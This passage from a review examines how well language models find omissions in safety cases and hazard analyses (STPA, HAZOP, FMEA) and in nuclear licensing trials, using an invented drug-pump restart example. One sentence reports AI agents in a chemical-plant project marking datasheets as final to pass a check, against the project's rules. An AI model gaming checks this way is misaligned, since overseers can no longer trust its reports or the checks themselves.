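The finding is correct, and a developer would want to know about it. But the gap it identifies is an unsupported claim, which is the easiest kind to find. The suggestion would fit almost any unsupported claim about a drug pump, since it doesn't name a cause of overinfusion or a situation where it might happen. A manufacturer could follow the suggestion without considering the restart problem.

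Gemini 2.0 Flash, with the same type of prompt and the same review step, also found the fault, but it wrongly reported that the goal "'Underinfusion' is mitigated" also lacked support. That goal has both sub-goals and evidence. The diagram labels both goals G3, and Yu and colleagues think the duplicate label caused the error.

The models were unreliable even for this kind of gap. All four missed some of the undeveloped elements in the pump and server arguments, and sometimes struggled to find any. Some of these gaps aren't real engineering omissions, because the server paper left the support for several goals out of its diagram to save space.

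### No named environment, mode or phase

Yu and colleagues print four excerpts from the reviews. Two concern the pump's goals, and a third is a list of duplicate labels. The fourth is DeepSeek-R1's criticism that two goals in the Apollo argument share the same operational testing logs, which may not support them if the logs do not comprehensively cover both design and operational scenarios. This is the closest example in the paper to a missing operating condition.

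This is a reasonable question about a self-driving car, but the model doesn't name a scenario that the logs might lack, such as heavy rain or a road with temporary markings. An engineer could raise the same objection to any test log. It resembles the objection Viger dismissed as useless, that some unconsidered factor might undermine a claim, although it at least identifies which evidence to check.

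Nor do operating conditions appear in the paper's classification of what the models did well and badly:

| Capabilities | Issues |
|---|---|
| Detailed responses (all models) | Hallucinations (all) |
| Finding inconsistencies (all) | Missing some duplicate elements (all) |
| Finding some undeveloped elements (all) | Missing other undeveloped elements (all) |
| Finding ambiguous goals (all) | Ignoring the required notation (all but Gemini) |
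| Concrete suggestions (all but GPT-4o) | Generic responses to the plain prompt (all but DeepSeek-R1) |
| Noticing departures from GSN conventions (all but Gemini) | Failing to pinpoint problems with the plain prompt (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) |

Some of the 960 reviews may still have named a missing condition. The assessor was classifying general abilities and might have recorded a good point about rain only as "detailed responses". Reading all the reviews and counting the conditions they name would show whether any did.

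The classification shows that three of the models flagged elements with the wrong kind of label, such as a context not marked C, under the plain prompt but sometimes missed them under the step-by-step instructions. This is a little worrying, because detailed instructions may make models more likely to miss faults that aren't listed, which would make it harder to find a condition that nobody had thought to list. A few observations about labels are thin evidence for that, though.

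### What agreement between the models means

Each model also scored the safety arguments. The average scores for each model, prompt and review step ranged from 2.5 to 3.75, and DeepSeek-R1's scores were generally the harshest. Nobody knows how many flaws the arguments have, so there is no way to tell whether a harsh score was more accurate than a lenient one.

Yu and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but works for more than two raters, to measure how much the models agreed with each other. Across the twelve combinations of prompt and review step, kappa ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 and was negative for nine, so the models agreed about as often as chance would predict.

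This result is less serious than it sounds, because raters who mostly give the same score can agree often and still have a kappa near zero, as with the two people who marked the cruise control defeaters. The standard form of Fleiss' kappa also treats scores of 3 and 4 as disagreeing as much as scores of 1 and 5.

Kappa on the scores can't show whether the models identified the same problems, which matters more for finding omissions than whether their scores agree. Two models might both give the pump argument a 3, one because of the overinfusion goal and the other because of a duplicate label. An engineer could find more missing conditions by using several models, but only if the models tend to miss different ones. Yu and colleagues didn't compare the problems that the models found.

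### Ratings without an answer key

The researchers had no reference list of the arguments' flaws, so they could not measure recall or the false alarm rate. They attribute this to the lack of public data, since companies keep real reviews confidential. That is a fair explanation for the deeper flaws, but they could have counted structural ones such as the duplicate labels in the pump argument, which are easy to list completely. Yu and colleagues say that the models consistently found at least half of the duplicates, which is the closest the study comes to reporting recall.

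An expert's rating can't replace a measure of recall. Suppose one review of the invented pump argument reports that "Overinfusion is mitigated" has no evidence, explains why this matters and suggests a suitable test. An assessor could give it the best mark on all three scales. A second review that makes the same points and also describes the restart after the battery has died can't score higher, although the extra finding might save a patient. The first review loses marks for omitting the restart only if the assessor thinks of it independently.

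The ratings depend heavily on the assessor. Two of the paper's authors, both with experience in software engineering and system assurance, separately rated a random sample of the reviews and agreed on guidelines. One of them then rated all 960. Yu and colleagues don't report how closely the two agreed on the sample. The reviewers in the study by Rohlinger and colleagues often disagreed about single defeaters, so a second person might well have rated these much longer reviews differently. An assurance expert may also know little about how nurses use pumps, and would then be less likely to notice that a review had missed a clinical condition.

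### Predicting a missing link

Another approach treats the argument as a graph of linked elements and trains a program to predict which links should exist. Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) tried this in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* on 46 human-written arguments, most of them about drones. They used 30 for training, 5 for tuning and 11 for testing.

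The program first represents each element as a list of numbers, or vector, which reflects its text and the elements around it. For elements *i* and *j*, with vectors **h**ᵢ and **h**ⱼ, the estimated probability of a link is:

p(link from *i* to *j*) = σ(**h**ᵢᵀ **W** **h**ⱼ)

The program learns the entries of the matrix **W** from the training arguments, and the function σ turns any score into a value between 0 and 1. The test uses equal numbers of real and false links.

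The measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that the program rates a randomly chosen real link above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best graph program scored 0.855, and the four main graph programs averaged 0.76. Three small language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, were given only the text of the elements and scored between 0.51 and 0.59. Because of their size, their scores are weak evidence of what a current large model could do.

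Link prediction could help with some omissions. If the pump argument contains a report on the lockout test but the author forgot to connect it to the overinfusion goal, the program might suggest the connection. It might also suggest linking a context element about battery power to a goal that doesn't account for it.

The program can only predict links between elements that are already in the argument. An argument with 27 elements has 27 × 26 = 702 possible directed links. If none of the elements mentions a restart, the program could rate every link perfectly and would still not show that restarts are missing. Ikhwantri and Marijan present the programs as tools for studying an argument's structure and say that the tools do not assess its quality directly.

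Their paper also reports recovery rates that could easily mislead someone interested in omissions. They compared arguments written by GPT-4o with human-written ones for the same systems, and report that GPT-4o's arguments recovered 75% of the human elements in one dataset and 99% in the other. The matching procedure they describe pairs each human element with a different GPT-4o element and sets no minimum similarity, so a pair could count as a match even if the two had nothing in common. The average similarity was only 0.04 to 0.1. The recovery rate seems to depend mainly on whether GPT-4o wrote enough elements to pair with the human ones. In the 75% dataset, its arguments averaged 17 elements and the human ones 24, a ratio of 71%. In the 99% dataset, GPT-4o's arguments were longer than the human ones.

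### From two pages to five hundred

The largest argument that Yu and colleagues tested has 76 elements. If those elements were as long as the human-written ones in Ikhwantri and Marijan's collection, which average about nine words, the argument would contain about 700 words, or roughly two pages. A 500-page air traffic control safety case with 400 words per page would contain 200,000 words, nearly 300 times as many. The two industrial arguments that Viger and his colleagues used for generating defeaters were also much larger than the four that the models reviewed here. The cruise control argument had 317 elements, and the particle accelerator argument had 506.

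A reviewer can show that a claim is wrong by pointing to one passage, but to show that a condition is missing, the reviewer has to check every place where the author might have covered it. If an engineer splits a 500-page safety case into 20 parts for a model to review separately, and only part 3 covers battery power, the model could report it as missing from the other 19. Giving the model all 500 pages at once avoids this, but the model then has to connect facts that may be hundreds of pages apart. It would also need the supporting documents.

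Yu and colleagues propose letting a model search the supporting documents during its review. That should reduce false complaints that evidence is missing when it exists elsewhere. It's less clear that searching would reveal new conditions, because the model has to choose what to search for. For example, a model could search for "restart after battery failure" and find that no document mentions it, but only if it had already identified the restart as a condition to check.

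### An industrial case with an auditor's list

A version of this search already exists for cybersecurity. In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) worked with the company Catalink on a wildfire monitoring system that must comply with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Their program uses a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. It starts from a legal requirement, searches the company's documents and writes an assurance case. It produced 70 cases covering seven requirements.

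Of the 356 items of evidence in these cases, 49 had no reference to a company document, and the researchers treat these as possible gaps in the documentation. The list of gaps is useful to a small company preparing for an assessment, but each gap is an item that the program looked for and could not trace to a document. Because the law supplies the requirements, the method is best suited to finding unsupported claims and omissions that can be checked against a list. A threat that neither the law nor the model mentions would not appear among the 49.

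Ikhwantri and colleagues also trained a smaller model to judge whether one statement supports another, and tested it on an independent auditor's records. It was right 88% of the time, on no more than 30 pairs of statements. They used the records only for this test, but the records may be more valuable than the result because they include the gaps that the auditor identified in the company's evidence. Researchers could give a model the same documents, ask it what was missing and compare its answers with the auditor's. The auditor's list of gaps would not be complete, but it would come from a real assessment by someone outside the research team.

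There seems to be no published study of a current frontier model reviewing a whole safety case. In the related-work survey of their 2026 paper on defeater cards, Gohar and colleagues cited only two works on whether language models could help review assurance cases: the study by Yu and colleagues and the NASA critique by Graydon and Lehman. Newer models would probably miss fewer duplicate labels and invent fewer elements, but it's unknown whether they would name more missing conditions. *SAFARI* (2026) tests several frontier models on real industrial material, but the models write hazard analyses for cars instead of reviewing a finished argument.

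## Comparisons of hazard analyses by models and by experts

A reviewer who can list a pump's dangerous conditions before reading the manufacturer's argument can then check whether the argument covers each one. In the experiments on clinical notes, listing facts and checking them one by one was the most effective method, but the model could take those facts from a transcript. For a pump, the reviewer has to produce the list through something like a hazard analysis. Since 2023, researchers have had language models attempt this with STPA, HAZOP, and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). In FMEA, engineers list the ways each part could fail and what would follow.

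In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) sort risks by whether the analysts know them and whether engineers in general do, using the model's training data as a stand-in for general knowledge. In their account, a model could help most with a risk that is well known in general but that the analysts have overlooked in the system they are studying, as in the air ambulance example. A model has less to offer on risks peculiar to a new device, unless the prompt describes the device in enough detail to work them out.

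### Correct items and missing items

Recall and validity are easy to confuse in this research. Recall is the share of the experts' items that the model found, and it is the only one of the two that measures omissions. Validity is the share of the model's items that are correct.

Suppose experts fill in the twelve cells of the pump's STPA table and agree that each describes a real danger. Model A lists eight unsafe commands, all correct, which cover mains and battery power. Model B lists 30, including the experts' twelve and six others that are correct.

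| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Items listed | 8 | 30 |
| Correct items | 8 | 18 |
| Validity | 100% | 60% |
| Experts' items found | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Recall | 67% | 100% |

Model A looks more reliable, but it missed every danger of restarting the pump. Most published figures measure the same kind of thing as the validity row.

In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) used ChatGPT in an STPA of a water heater. They asked it 78 yes-or-no questions about three increasingly complex versions of the heater, such as whether switching on the heating element too early could make the outgoing water hotter than 90°C. They classified every word of the answers. In 50 answers (64%), at least some of the text was correct and useful, while 46 answers (59%) contained something incorrect. Incorrect words rose from 11% of the text for the simplest heater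 to 36% for the most complex.

These results are out of date, since the model dates from January 2023. Even if they were new, they would be little evidence about whether models can detect omissions, because Diemert and Weber supplied every command, every type of unsafe command and every dangerous event, and the model only had to judge the combinations they listed.

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) reports that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe commands that GPT-4 wrote for an STPA in a study by Charalampidou, Zeleskidis and Dokas (2024). This is also a measure of validity.

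*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher figures. The researchers gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, a diagram of an aircraft's wheel brake controls, a list of losses and hazards, and examples from the STPA Handbook. They asked it for 50 unsafe commands and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA judged 39 of the commands (78%) and 49 of the scenarios (98%) correct and useful.

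The 98% figure overstates how many scenarios were useful. The hazard list included hazards from other systems in the handbook, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned these. In one, a satellite communication error prevents the collection of scientific data. The annotators marked all 22 as correct and useful, and Raeisdanaei and colleagues defend this by arguing that a scenario may explain a listed hazard without involving any of the system's commands. But a scenario about satellite communication does not help an engineer analyse wheel brakes. If those 22 are not counted as useful, the number of useful scenarios falls to 27 out of 50, or 54%.

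The lowest figures are for HAZOP. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model the same piping diagram of a process plant and had each write a full HAZOP worksheet without help. Only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. The Gemini model wrote the most scenarios, an average of 34.3 per worksheet. At those rates, about 7 to 13 of these would have been valid.

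Yet all four models' worksheets were very similar in wording to an expert's, with F1 scores above 86%. The two results are compatible because HAZOP worksheets have a standard vocabulary. "Valve stuck open, pressure rises" and "valve stuck closed, pressure rises" are almost the same text, but usually only one is true for a given valve. The similarity score therefore can't replace a measure of recall, although it is the only comparison with the expert's list that Lee and colleagues report in their summary.

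### Studies that compared the lists

Qi and colleagues did compare the items themselves. They had ChatGPT perform an STPA of a car's automatic emergency brake and of a system that adjusts electricity demand, and compared its unsafe commands with published analyses by human experts. They worked with the model in three ways:

- With a single request for the whole analysis, the model missed some of the experts' items but found some new ones.
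- With a separate instruction for each step of STPA, it found all of the experts' items and more.
- When experts also studied each answer and used it to write the next question, the combined analysis found the most.

The 2023 model reached 100% recall against an expert list that was easy to match. For the brake command, the list has four items: the command doesn't come, it comes when there is no risk of collision, it comes too late, or the braking lasts too long or too short a time. These are little more than the four columns of the STPA table, which anyone who knows the method could write down. The only context they include is the absence of a collision risk. None involves an icy road, a trailer or a child running out from behind a parked car, so the comparison could not show whether the model would miss such conditions.

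In another of their experiments, validity rose while coverage fell. They used three kinds of prompt to ask about each of 38 commands in the electricity system. Compared with a general prompt, one that spelled out the parts of an STPA entry raised the share of correct items by six percentage points but produced an average of 1.5 fewer correct items per command. A team that chose its prompt by validity alone would therefore have picked the one that listed fewer real dangers.

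*Proactive safety reasoning in human-robot collaboration in disassembly* also reports a high hazard recall, 92%, for a system that analyses how people and robots take apart electric car batteries. The system used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, with a document search and a knowledge graph, which is a store of linked facts. Its BLEU score, which measures shared wording, was 68.3 out of 100. Two engineers who described the same hazards independently would rarely use such similar wording. The reference answers probably overlap with the documents that the model could search, in which case the 92% mostly measures how well it looked things up.

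Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* also combines a model with a document search, for a factory where people work alongside machines. An engineer reviews the system description and requirements before the model proposes hazards. This method gave better results than only prompting an off-the-shelf model and took less expert time than the usual workshops, but its list of hazards was less complete than one written by experts alone.

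Other researchers asked experts to rate completeness. In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?* (Collier, Gruss and Abrahams, 2024), GPT-3.5 wrote FMEAs for six consumer products, and 13 product safety professionals assessed five of them. They rated the list of failure modes good or better for completeness in 19 of 24 assessments (79%). But one expert pointed out that the list for a fire extinguisher left out the pressure vessel, a major component that needs regular inspection by an outside body. As with the reviews of whole arguments, the rating depends on whether the assessor thinks of the missing item. Seldon (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models*, and *AI-assisted HAZOP* (2025), which analyses a portable water plant, also relied on experts to judge how complete the models' work was.

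The measures compare as follows:

| Study | Model | Validity | Experts' items found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diemert and Weber | ChatGPT, January 2023 | 64% of answers partly useful | Not measured |
| Qi and colleagues | ChatGPT, 2023 | Highest with an STPA-specific prompt | All, with step-by-step instructions |
| Collier and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 71% of ratings good or better | Rated only: 79% good or better |
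| Raeisdanaei and colleagues | GPT-4o | 78% of commands, 98% of scenarios | Not measured |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-4o and three others | 19% to 37% of scenarios | Text similarity only |
| *Proactive safety reasoning* | GPT-4.1 with document search | 97% "compliance precision" | 92% |

Raeisdanaei and colleagues measured recall on a narrower task, in which GPT-4o had to decide which hazards could lead to which losses. Across 75 hazard-loss pairs from five systems in the STPA Handbook, it found every link in the handbook and proposed some that the handbook lacks. One of these, in a radiotherapy example, connects the needless exposure of a non-patient to radiation with the loss "physical injury to a patient or nonpatient". The two clearly belong together, so the model found a real omission in an expert analysis. However, the handbook already listed both the hazard and the loss, and only the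 link between them was missing.

### What the models left out

The clearest evidence that models miss operating conditions comes from *SAFARI*, a 2026 benchmark built from about 3,000 industrial hazard cases for cars. The models often identified the main malfunction but left out the context that made it dangerous, such as a bend, a slippery surface, poor visibility or the surrounding traffic. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the items that models miss are contexts, phases or component failures.

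The models did not have to identify these contexts, because the task includes the operating scenario. A model might receive a case about losing steering assistance on a wet bend and describe the hazard only as a loss of steering assistance. If a reviewer then used that description as a checklist item, a safety argument that covered steering failures only on straight, dry roads would pass. This error may be easier to correct than a failure to identify the conditions, since a form with a required field for road conditions might be enough. The models also often misjudged whether a driver could avoid the accident, which depends partly on the same conditions.

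*HARNESS* (2025) describes a system that reads a plan for hazardous work at a US Department of Energy site, searches records of past incidents and writes a report on the dangers. Its reports were similarly incomplete, covering the major hazards but missing some that were specific to a facility. GPT-4 graded 20 of them and gave them 5 out of 5 for accuracy but only 3 for completeness. This is weak evidence, because GPT-4 is a language model and the language models that judged clinical notes were poor at noticing omissions.

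Older models' hazard analyses tended to focus on broken parts. In the demonstration *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), the user uploaded the STPA Handbook and asked for the hazards of a telecommunications satellite. ChatGPT listed malfunctions, such as a fault in the temperature control system. None was a hazard in the handbook's sense, which is a dangerous state of the whole system. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out an STPA and a second analysis of how variations in everyday tasks combine. Neither model treated the system as a whole, and both failed to build on their own earlier answers. The second failing matters for operating conditions because a context identified in the third step of STPA is lost if the model doesn't use it in the fourth.

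*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 papers published from 2023 to 2026 on language models in safety engineering. It lists missed rare hazards, generic or duplicate entries, and unstated assumptions among the common faults in studies that relied mainly on prompting.

Different models may miss different hazards. Collier and colleagues also ran their prompts on GPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity, and each listed some hazards that the others missed, but none listed them all. Combining the lists would therefore raise recall, though Collier and colleagues found merging them by hand laborious.

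### Making a model fill in every cell

Raeisdanaei and colleagues' program asks for a fixed number of unsafe commands, so the model chooses which commands and types to write about. It could produce 50 correct items and never consider what happens if one of the commands stops too soon. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool that prevents this:

1. The model reads a system description and freely writes the losses, the hazards and the control structure.
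2. The program creates one slot for each combination of controller, command and type of unsafe command.
3. The model must fill every slot, either with an unsafe command or with a reason why that type doesn't apply.
4. For each unsafe command, the program creates another slot for a safety constraint that would prevent it.
5. Automatic checks look for faults such as vague wording and unverified standards. If they find any, the program won't produce a PDF of the report unless an engineer gives a written reason for overriding them.

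This guarantees that every column of the table has at least one entry, but some rows could still be empty. The program doesn't create a separate slot for each context, so the pump's "start infusion" command would get four slots instead of twelve. The model could correctly fill the "given" slot with a dose that starts within eight minutes of the last one while the pump is on mains power, and nothing would then require it to consider the same command after a restart.

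A stricter tool could create a slot for every context that an engineer lists. The pump would then get its twelve slots, and the model would have to examine the restart if someone had listed it.

A program could also build the contexts from facts in the system description. The pump runs on mains or battery power, its record of the last dose is intact or erased, and the last dose was less or more than eight minutes ago. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 contexts and 32 slots. One of the contexts is mains power, an erased record and a recent dose, which is the restart problem. An engineer who notices that the record can be erased would get this context without having to think of a restart.

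| Method | Slots for "start infusion" | Is the restart examined? | Is the air ambulance examined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a number of items | None | Only if the model thinks of it | Only if the model thinks of it |
| One slot per type | 4 | Only if the model thinks of it | Only if the model thinks of it |
| One slot per type and listed context | 12 | Yes, if someone listed it | Only if someone lists it |
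| One slot per type and combination of facts | 32 | Yes | No, unless location is one of the facts |

The combinations would help find omissions that can be derived from the design, but not those that depend on information outside the documents. Ten facts with two values each would give 4,096 slots for one command, which a model could fill but an engineer would struggle to check.

The results from Tetteh and colleagues' tool still depend heavily on the part that the model writes freely. They tested five models on an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe commands per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. With four types per command, 183 entries require at least 46 commands, while 45 could come from as few as 12. The program applied the same rule to both models, so GPT-4o either put far fewer commands in its control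 structure or marked many more slots as not applicable. Both analyses would count as complete. Tetteh and colleagues didn't compare either with an expert's analysis of the same system.

A slot may also be filled without containing any analysis. When DeepSeek-V3's answers for eight slots were cut off, the program recorded those slots as "not applicable". An auditor can discover this from the record, but someone who reads only the finished table could take the entry as a judgement that no danger exists. *ChemE-as-Code* (2026), a project in which AI agents design chemical plants, had a comparable problem. A reviewer found datasheets that had been marked as final to pass a check, although the project's rules required them to remain drafts until someone had checked them.

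Tetteh and colleagues also report what looks like high recall from a 2026 model. They had Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 analyse the tool itself, then checked the analyses for eight principles that such a tool should follow, such as keeping a log of every request to the model. Together, the two models' analyses covered all eight, while those of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini covered three. The newer pair also covered all eight for a program that reviews code, even though the program's description didn't mention logs or several other principles.

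But the prompt contained the eight principles, so the models did not have to think of them. The score is also based on keywords in the text, not an expert's judgement of the analysis. The result suggests that the stronger models were better at recognising which items on a list apply to a system, which would be valuable for checking a safety case against a regulator's guidance. When the researchers removed the principles from the prompt, the weaker pair of models still mentioned an average of 4.7 of the eight over three runs. The researchers did not report the same test with the stronger pair.

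### Models that propose new conditions

A model can suggest a condition that nobody listed if the prompt allows it. In Diemert and Weber's preliminary trials, ChatGPT suggested dangers that they had not described, such as the water in the tank freezing. They stopped this by adding the sentence "There are no more dangerous events" to the description, because they wanted the model to address only the questions they were scoring. A safety reviewer would want to omit that sentence so that the model could suggest missing conditions.

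The freezing-water example also shows why such suggestions are hard to score. In Diemert and Weber's description, the surroundings stay above 0°C and the incoming water is at least 5°C. The tank can't freeze under those conditions, so an assessor could reasonably call the suggestion a mistake. But somebody may install the heater in an unheated building and switch it off for the winter. As with the air ambulance, whether the suggestion is an error or a discovery depends on whether the stated limit is reasonable.

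Models can name phases of operation too. GPT-4o's first five unsafe commands for the wheel brakes included ones set during an emergency landing, during the takeoff roll and after a rejected takeoff. However, Raeisdanaei and colleagues had put examples from the handbook in the prompt, and they acknowledge that the handbook's analyses may have been in the training data. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reports another study in which ChatGPT named failure modes that human analysts had missed, in examples that included electric scooters and car seats. This is encouraging, but a new failure mode does not necessarily involve a new operating condition.

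Researchers who try to generate unusual scenarios have trouble measuring success. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) scores each generated scenario by its similarity to real events described in voluntarily submitted aviation incident reports. This filters out nonsense, but it also gives low scores to plausible events that have never occurred, which may be the ones a reviewer needs. The reports are also biased, because people can report only what they noticed and survived. The paper acknowledges both problems and suggests that expert ratings could help with the first.

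In *Welcome Your New AI Teammate*, Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024) automated as much of the hazard analysis for automated vehicles as they could and concluded that expert review remained crucial. Little of the literature that Gangopadhyay and colleagues reviewed deals directly with medical devices. They use an infusion pump to explain what an analysis should cover, including use under time pressure, patients unusually sensitive to a drug, and how the pump fits into clinical work. They propose testing models on unpublished devices against experts' reference analyses, with coverage as one of the measures. There seems to be no published study in which a model proposes the operating conditions of a vehicle, drone or medical device and researchers count how many of the experts' conditions it found.

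Models can produce plenty of hazard analyses, but there are few reference analyses to compare them with. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) can produce about 200 rows of a HAZOP worksheet in 20 minutes, but had to rely on experts' impressions to evaluate them because few industrial HAZOPs are available. In November 2026, *ChemE-as-Code* published an agent's HAZOP of an ammonia plant. It divides the plant into 16 sections and describes 67 deviations and 72 accident scenarios, with 46 recommended actions. No HAZOP team has reviewed it, so its recall is unknown.

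## Trials in nuclear licensing

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's civilian reactors, has a large record of what expert reviewers found missing from real safety documents. Most of the hazard analysis studies lacked such a record. When an application leaves out something the reviewers need, they send the company a formal request for additional information (RAI). Since 2025 the NRC has used a language model in some of its reviews, and US government laboratories have tried models on the documents that applicants submit.

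### How a gap becomes a public question

A company that wants to build a reactor, or change one it runs, sends the NRC an application that includes a safety analysis. An NRC project manager first checks whether the application covers the required elements. Specialists then examine it and start drafting the safety evaluation, in which the NRC gives its reasons for accepting or rejecting the proposal. Nakanishi, in *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews*, describes this early draft as an evaluation "with holes", which are filled by the company's answers to the NRC's requests for additional information (RAIs).

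The NRC's *Processing Requests for Additional Information* (2021), an instruction to its staff, divides an RAI into three parts. If the NRC licensed drug pumps, an RAI about the restart problem might read:

1. *Regulatory basis.* The rules require a pump to prevent overinfusion.
2. *Issue.* According to the system description, the pump loses its record of the last dose when it loses all power. The application does not explain how the lockout works after a restart.
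3. *Question.* How does the pump prevent a second dose within eight minutes of the first when power returns?

NRC staff must write each request for additional information (RAI) clearly enough for a member of the public to understand what is missing and why the NRC needs it. The questions and answers go into the docket, a dated file that is public except for its confidential parts. A researcher could therefore give a model an application as first submitted and count how many of the later RAIs the model anticipates. The review of a single NuScale small reactor design produced more than 4,000 RAI questions, according to *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026).

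RAIs would still be an imperfect answer key. Staff sometimes send one when nothing is missing, for example to get the inputs for a calculation they want to repeat. Some concern changes the company made during the review, such as NuScale's redesign of its emergency cooling valves, which no model could have predicted from the original application. Every RAI also needs a basis in regulation, which probably favours omissions that can be found by checking against a list. RAIs also leave out any omission the reviewers didn't notice.

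In one example from the NRC's instruction, an applicant ruled out a condition by stating that eleven radioactive substances were "not expected to exist" in the air where workers handle used fuel. The plant's existing safety report treated them as present in very small amounts. In the example request for additional information (RAI), the reviewer asks why some of them would no longer contribute, because high concentrations could expose workers to more radiation or complicate refuelling. The reviewer found the problem by comparing the applicant's statement with an older document. A language model could make the same comparison if it had both documents.

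### SimplifAI and the questions of earlier reviewers

SimplifAI, the NRC's internal chatbot, runs on an OpenAI model and answers from NRC documents instead of the web, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). The NRC launched it in August 2025. The following month, Nakanishi, a branch chief, told a public workshop how his colleagues were using it to review power uprates, which are permissions to run existing reactors at higher power. These reviews cover about 120 technical areas and involve 17 technical branches, and the NRC wants to finish each in under 12 months. The agency has many earlier applications, requests for additional information (RAIs) and evaluations to draw on.

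The staff use two "companions", which are versions of SimplifAI with their own instructions, prewritten prompts and selected documents. The project manager's companion summarises the application and checks whether it addresses the required elements. It can also sort the application's technical sections into three bins for a graded review, in which some sections get more scrutiny than others, and it is prompted to give a reason for each choice. Sorting mistakes could greatly affect whether omissions are caught, because a specialist who might have noticed a missing condition would give less attention to a section wrongly assigned to lighter review.

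The technical reviewer's companion compares the application with precedents and checks it against past RAIs. Past RAIs make a better list for finding omissions than regulations alone because they record what applicants forgot. If reviewers had asked the makers of three earlier pumps about restarts, SimplifAI could prompt the reviewer of a fourth to ask too, but it would help much less with the first pump that had the problem. The NRC is also reconsidering which of its old RAIs are still necessary, so somebody will have to decide which questions to drop from the list.

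Nakanishi concludes that managers should be realistic with staff about what AI can do, that a person must remain in charge, and that the tool works best with tested prompts and carefully selected documents. The staff were testing prompts on current applications, but the slides don't show how many gaps SimplifAI found or missed.

Later NRC publications don't report results either. In January 2026 the NRC's *How We Are Using AI* listed SimplifAI as deployed. Two months later Basia Sall, the chief data officer, told FedScoop that most of the agency's AI uses were still pilots. The NRC's *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* commits the agency to performance indicators but doesn't define them. In November the NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is the term a presidential order now requires for AI, mentioned a September workshop on internal uses but gave no results from it.

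The Nuclear Energy Institute (2025), an industry trade association, planned a six-month pilot of a tool for identifying regulatory requirements. It wanted to learn whether users were comfortable with such tools, which kind they preferred, how valuable they found them and what the tools cost. The answers would not show how many requirements the tool missed.

### Gordian's 208 pages

In March, the Department of Energy (2026) announced a trial of Gordian, a program from Everstar. Gordian converted a preliminary safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor, written for the Department's own approval process, into part of an NRC licence application. It produced 208 pages in about a day.

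The Department also says that Gordian "comprehensively identified" missing or incomplete information. That is a claim about recall, but the Department doesn't publish the gaps or say how many there were.

One expert checked the result for accuracy, missing information, consistency and grammar. The expert considered it about what one would expect of a "Revision 0" document, or first version, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* lists the NRC among the collaborators, but the Energy Department's announcement does not.

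A spokesperson for the Department told Nuclear News that the output was incomplete because the preliminary analysis was incomplete, not because the tool had failed. That is a fair defense of a drafting tool, but an incomplete source document is the right test for a reviewing tool. If experts had listed the document's gaps beforehand, the trial would have measured the share of them that the tool found.

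Gordian also had difficulty distinguishing a parameter's safety limits from its operating range. The operating range is the set of values at which the equipment normally runs, while a safety limit is a value it must not pass. Suppose the painkiller pump normally works in a ward at 18 to 26°C, and its drug becomes unsafe above 40°C. A program that took 40°C as the top of the operating range would treat a 39°C ward as ordinary use, even though it is only 1°C below the limit. If the program took 26°C as the safety limit, it might leave out a hot afternoon when the air conditioning fails, because it would class that heat as something the pump was never meant to survive.

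This is the most relevant weakness reported in these trials, since a model that misreads the required conditions can't check whether an argument covers them. But neither the Department nor Nuclear News says how often Gordian made the mistake. The Department plans to add a second agent to check drafts against NRC guidance and to introduce a scheme for scoring Gordian's performance.

### What an older model left out

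In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) give more detail about omissions. At Idaho National Laboratory, they used a Microsoft drafting tool to write the first chapter of a safety analysis for a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor in a test building. The tool ran on GPT-4o because the government cloud service offered nothing newer than the GPT-4 series.

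Nuclear safety analysts found that the chapter lacked critical facts about the facility, gave few numbers and left the boundaries between systems unclear. It also described features of other reactors, such as controlling the reaction with boric acid. One reviewer objected to the reactor's stated power of 600 megawatts, because the building was designed for reactors of up to 20 megawatts.

Engineers had not yet finalised some of the missing values. Others may have been in tables and diagrams that the tool could not read. The two cases look the same in a draft, but only the unfinalised values are gaps in the safety analysis.

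The researchers also gave three models the same prompt for one section, on the facility's major structures, and scored the results from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent):

| | GPT-4o in Microsoft's tool | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical detail | 2 | 3 | 5 |
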